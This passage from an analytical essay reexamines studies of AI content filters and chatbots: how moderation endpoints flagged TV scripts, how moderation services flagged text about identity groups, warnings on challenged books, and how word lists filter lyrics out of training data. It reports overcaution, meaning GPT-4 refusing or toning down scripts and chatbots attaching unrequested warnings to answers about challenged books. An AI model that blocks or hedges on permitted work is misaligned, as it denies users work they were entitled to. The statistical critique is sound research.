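The flagging rate for GPT-4's output probably understates what users lost. Some of that output was an apology for not writing the script, which a filter would not normally flag, so a refusal would count as a pass. GPT-4 also seems to have toned stories down, since the endpoint flagged prompts containing the longest synopses more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them.

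The endpoint flagged at least one GPT-3.5 script for 96% of the shows and at least one GPT-4 script for 90%. That comparison favours GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts per synopsis and GPT-4 wrote one, giving an average show 66 GPT-3.5 scripts and 33 GPT-4 scripts. The share of individual scripts flagged differed by only 1.4 percentage points between the two models.

Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag. The five shows with the highest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, all above 45%. In a regression on age rating and genre, the chance of a flag was 26 percentage points higher for dramas, 25 for animation, 23 for science fiction, 22 for horror and 17 for crime. The animation result came largely from harassment scores, which is understandable because the group includes *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*.

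The regression appears to treat episodes as independent, but each show supplied about 14 of them, usually in the same genre. If results within a show had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors would be 2.2 times as large. Drama, crime and science fiction would still be statistically significant, but animation, horror, fantasy, thriller and the age rating would not.

The researchers also looked briefly at identity, using tags that IMDb users had attached to episodes. They used only the longest synopses, which existed for just 528 episodes. Jewish content scored higher for harassment than Muslim or Christian content, and lesbian content scored higher for sexual content than gay or straight content. The team called the results inconclusive because so few episodes carried each tag. With eleven categories of violation and many tags to compare, some such differences would also appear by chance.

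### Nine groups and five services

Three of the same researchers worked on the second audit, which examined identity. Proebsting and colleagues ran 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 longer ones through five systems: Perspective API, Google's moderation service, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard and a moderation prompt that Anthropic published for Claude. The table gives the speech suppression ratios for the longer texts on the three services that return flags. A ratio of 2 means the service wrongly flagged a group's texts at twice the overall rate.

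| Group | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.05 | 1.49 | 2.96 |
| Women | 2.95 | 0.51 | 1.46 |
| Non-Christian | 4.35 | 2.35 | 2.26 |
| Christian | 1.51 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Non-white | 2.95 | 0.57 | 1.53 |
| White | 1.75 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| LGBT | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Straight | 1.98 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability | 2.88 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

These figures do not consistently show filters silencing minorities. Men have the highest ratio on two of the three services. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged texts about straight people slightly more often than texts about LGBT people, although the intervals overlap.

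They also don't fully match the study's own summary that every service is more likely to suppress identity-related text. On the longer texts, Llama Guard had ratios below 1 for six of the nine groups, and it wrongly flagged texts about women only half as often as texts in general. OpenAI's ratios for straight and Christian content are well above 1, although these are supposed to be the exceptions that filters mostly spare.

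The ratio for non-white content was at least as high as the ratio for white content on all six measures in the audit, and 1.7 times as high on OpenAI's flags. The researchers describe the results for the two groups as similar, and the intervals overlap, partly because only 326 of the longer texts carried the white tag. The six measures come from the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a difference than agreement among independent measures would be. Even so, the results are a poor basis for concluding that the services treat the two groups alike.

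Proebsting and colleagues support their main finding with regressions that predict wrongful flags from the nine identity tags, text length and a few other features. Non-Christian content stands out, with about 3.8 times the odds of a wrongful flag on Anthropic's prompt, 5.4 times on Llama Guard and 3.1 times on OpenAI's endpoint. However, 96% of the texts in the study were short, and the regressions assume that each identity has the same effect in a comment as in a film plot. In the Llama Guard regression, white content has more than three times the odds of a wrongful flag, but on the longer texts Llama Guard flagged white content half as often as average. Auditors of films or novels should therefore use the results for longer texts instead of these regressions.

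### How pooling enlarged the gaps

Even the longer texts combine film plots, television synopses of three lengths, and a set of texts that OpenAI had released for testing moderation systems. The next table separates these for OpenAI's flags, showing the worst-affected group in each set and the overall false positive rates calculated from the published counts.

| Texts | Overall false positive rate | Worst-affected group | Ratio | Wrongful flags in that group |
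|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set | 14% | Non-Christian | 4.22 | 23 of 39 |
| Film plots | 7% | Non-Christian | 1.64 | 8 of 68 |
| Television, short synopses | 0.3% | Men | 46.87 | 3 of 20 |
| Television, medium synopses | 1.4% | Men | 6.90 | 2 of 20 |
| Television, long synopses | 9% | Non-white | 3.13 | 7 of 26 |
| All longer texts | 3% | Men | 5.05 | 72 of about 450 |

Men's ratio was 5.05 when the sets were pooled, but no group had a ratio above 1.64 on film plots. Pooling affects the ratio because the endpoint flagged some kinds of text far more often than others. OpenAI's test set had the highest error rate and supplied 384 of the 784 texts tagged as being about men.

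The way that set was tagged adds to the problem. A text counted as being about men if it contained any word from a list that included swear words such as "dick" and "prick" as well as "father" and "husband". A post about parking could therefore count as being about men because it contained a swear word. The list for women had the same problem, but it affected their ratio less because most of the texts counted as being about women were film plots.

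The non-Christian result also shrinks when only films are counted. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 33 of the longer non-Christian texts, and 23 of them came from the test set. Among films, it flagged 8 of 68, or 12% (95% interval 6% to 22%). That interval includes the 7% rate for all films.

A group's ratio can also rise because its texts are of a kind the endpoint often flags. Film plots made up 78% of the women's texts, while short and medium television synopses made up 57% of the LGBT texts. If the endpoint had treated every group identically within each kind of text, the pooled ratio would still have been well above 2 for women and not far above 1 for LGBT content.

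The largest number in the table, 46.87, is based on three synopses. The researchers tagged television largely by show, so the 20 men's episodes could be a season or two of one programme. The 20 medium synopses may well describe the same 20 episodes. The study's confidence intervals appear to come from resampling individual texts, which treats texts about the same show or episode as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

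Proebsting and colleagues single out Perspective API for praise because its worst ratio was only 1.22 on the longer texts and 1.58 on the short ones. But Perspective returns scores rather than flags, so its ratios compare median scores, which can hide differences in how often texts would be flagged. OpenAI's endpoint returns both scores and flags, and for longer texts about men, its ratio was 1.79 by score and 5.05 by flag. Perspective may well have been fairer than the others, but a ratio of medians can't establish that.

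### Do violent plots explain the gaps?

For each service, the researchers read 50 longer texts that it had wrongly flagged or given a high score, to find out why it made mistakes. A text could fall into several categories.

| Service | Violence | Sexual content | Politics | No category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 24 | 11 | 3 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 32 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
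| Llama Guard | 11 | 3 | 2 | 34 |
| Google | 30 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

Violence was the most common theme in flagged synopses for every service except Llama Guard, which mostly flagged synopses that looked harmless. Among the short texts, politics was the most common theme for every service except Perspective. These counts lack a baseline because nobody read a sample of the synopses that passed. If half of all film plots mention a killing, finding killings in 29 of 50 flagged synopses is not very informative.

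Still, violence is a plausible cause of several gaps, because the men's group includes films about kings and the non-Christian group includes films about Satanism. It could also explain the low ratios for straight content. Mahomed and colleagues found that comedy and romance scored lowest of all genres, so a filter that reacted only to violence would flag few of the straight group's romantic comedies, regardless of the couple's sexuality.

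The services returned extra flags for self-harm on disability content, for sexual content on both straight and LGBT content, and for hate on non-Christian content. Proebsting and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes and text associations. But they took some of the disability films from Wikipedia's categories for mental disorders and mental health, and plots about depression often involve suicide, so some of the self-harm flags may reflect the plots themselves. Google's ratio for non-Christian content (3.58) may be high partly because Google has a category for religion and belief.

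One part of the audit controls for content by reusing Dixon and colleagues' sentence templates, in which only the identity word changes. Dividing one group's ratio by the other's compares the two groups directly.

| Comparison | Llama Guard, templates | Llama Guard, longer texts | Anthropic, templates | Anthropic, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men ÷ women | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Non-Christian ÷ Christian | 2.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
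| LGBT ÷ straight | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Non-white ÷ white | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The gap between men and women nearly disappears in the templates, so it probably comes from what the longer texts describe. The religious gap remains, with both services wrongly flagging harmless phrases with words such as "Muslim" or "Jewish" more often than the same phrases with words such as "Catholic". These phrases have no plot that could explain the difference, so they are the best evidence in the audit that a filter reacts to identity itself. But the templates are only a few words long, so they can't show how much of the gap between films has the same cause. OpenAI's endpoint is missing from the table because OpenAI trained it on similar templates. It wrongly flagged almost none of the templates except those about sexual orientation.

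Proebsting and colleagues published the texts and every service's output. Another team could therefore have readers rate the violence in each synopsis and repeat the comparison among films with equal ratings, without rerunning the filters.

The services have changed since 2024, and Perspective is closing. Stranisci and colleagues tested newer guard models on web text and found that Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often (3.5% against 5.7%) because it had no words associated with them. But the researchers did not match the sentences on content.

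### Warnings about challenged books

Yu and colleagues asked six chatbots 17 questions about each of 200 challenged and 200 unchallenged books in February 2026. The chatbots refused in 0.07% of cases but gave warnings far more often. Of the 30 refusals, 27 concerned challenged books, and ten of those came from DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Warnings, challenged books | Warnings, unchallenged books | Gap in points |
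|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 |

The researchers conclude that chatbots have moved from refusing to warning. This fairly describes how these models, all since superseded, discussed well-known books. The findings do not show whether the models would have quoted the books or written similar scenes, because none of the 17 questions involved either task.

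The two sets of books differ in much more than whether anyone complained about them. The challenged set includes *Fifty Shades of Grey* and *Lolita*, and the unchallenged set includes *Pride and Prejudice* and *Great Expectations*. Sexual content is also an estimated 60 percentage points more common in the challenged set. If chatbots were 19 points more likely to add a warning to a book with sexual content, that difference would produce the entire average gap of 11.2 points, even if complaints had no effect on the warnings.

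At least one label is also wrong. The unchallenged set includes *The Kite Runner*, which was among the American Library Association's ten most challenged books of 2017. A footnote incorrectly states that the novel had only isolated challenges and appears on none of the association's lists. Such an error makes the two sets more alike, so it would tend to shrink the measured gap.

Several of the questions presuppose controversy, including the one that produced the largest gap (19.0 points), which was about why a book had been challenged. The researchers' program also counted the word "explicit" as a warning, so a chatbot that correctly answered that parents had objected to explicit scenes would have been counted as giving one. The gap therefore partly measures whether the chatbot answered correctly.

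The gap depended more on whether the question involved a young reader than on whether its wording was loaded. Leaving out the three questions that mention controversy or restriction barely changes the mean gap across questions, from 9.1 to 9.0 points. A request for a tenth-grade lesson plan, which does not mention controversy, produced a gap of 18.8 points. The four plainest questions, such as asking for a plot summary or a recommendation, produced gaps of only 2.7 to 5.8 points.

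The study reports a mean gap of 9.1 points across the 17 questions and 11.2 points across the six models. The two figures should be equal, because every model answered every question about every book, and the study does not explain the difference.

The significance tests treat all 40,800 answers as independent, although each book accounts for 102 of them. The main result, an 11-point gap, would still be statistically significant even if all 102 answers about each book had agreed. The study would then have only 400 independent observations, and the gap would have a p-value of about 0.02.

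The smaller results are less certain. Yu and colleagues also counted hedging phrases such as "it depends on", and report that every model's gap in hedging was significant at the 0.001 level. But the published rates give a p-value of about 0.015 for DeepSeek-V3's 1.9-point gap, even if every answer is treated as independent. Accounting for repeated books would weaken the evidence further.

The published tables don't break warnings down by theme, so they can't show whether the warnings have a disparate impact. They show that answers about challenged books mentioned LGBTQ+ themes 24.6% of the time. That is close to the share of challenged books in that category (25%), so there is little sign that the answers exaggerated these themes. To find out whether the warnings disadvantage gay authors or characters, an auditor would have to compare warnings for novels about gay couples with warnings for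 equally explicit novels about straight couples.

### Lyrics

The best evidence on lyrics concerns training data. Deas and colleagues looked at C4, a collection of web pages that developers have used to train language models, before and after its makers filtered it with a list of banned words. Filtering cut the collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. The number of documents that a classifier identified as African American English fell by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

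Part of that difference may be justified. The classifier was often wrong, and nobody checked how many of the removed pages were pornography or abuse. But the list may also have removed lyrics that use a banned word as a joke or a greeting.

About 15% of the documents identified as African American English in the unfiltered collection, and 12% in the filtered one, shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric. If those percentages apply to the counts above, the word list removed about half of the documents that overlapped with lyrics. Deas and colleagues think the true overlap is probably higher, because their collection of lyrics is incomplete. However, some matches may be accidental, because eight tokens can be a common phrase.

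The researchers then scored 10,000 hip-hop and rap songs with 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Twelve scored the lyrics lower on average than tweets in African American English, so they were more likely to discard the lyrics. But the songs were about 22 times as long as the tweets, and the study did not adjust for length or swearing.

The study also included no songs from other genres. A filter that discards rap lyrics might discard country lyrics just as often, because both have repeated choruses and lines that break off in odd places. Running the same 16 filters over 10,000 country or rock songs of similar length would be a simple test.

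Whether discarding lyrics is a mistake depends on what the collection is for. Deas and colleagues worry that a model that learns African American English mainly from hip-hop will get a distorted picture of it, so they might welcome a filter that kept more transcripts of everyday speech and fewer songs. A rapper whose work is removed from the training data has a different complaint, which the study was not designed to assess.

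Research on explicit-lyrics detectors leaves the same gap. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán note that a wrongly flagged song may disappear from playlists or carry a warning that harms the artist's reputation. They tested their detector only on Spanish-language reggaeton and trap, so they could not tell whether it flags those genres more readily than Spanish pop. Sticco describes a growing body of work that uses language models to rate lyrics, but researchers use those ratings to study the songs and how they have changed over time.

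As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have tested content filters on songs matched across groups. One reason may be a shortage of matches. *Tuning Into Bias* (2024) used a program to group songs by the words that tend to occur together in them. In the cluster built around the n-word and the b-word, 89.2% of the songs were rap, and the cluster became common only in the 1990s. In a corpus with the same mix, an auditor would find about one song from another genre for every eight rap songs, before matching on year, length or violence.
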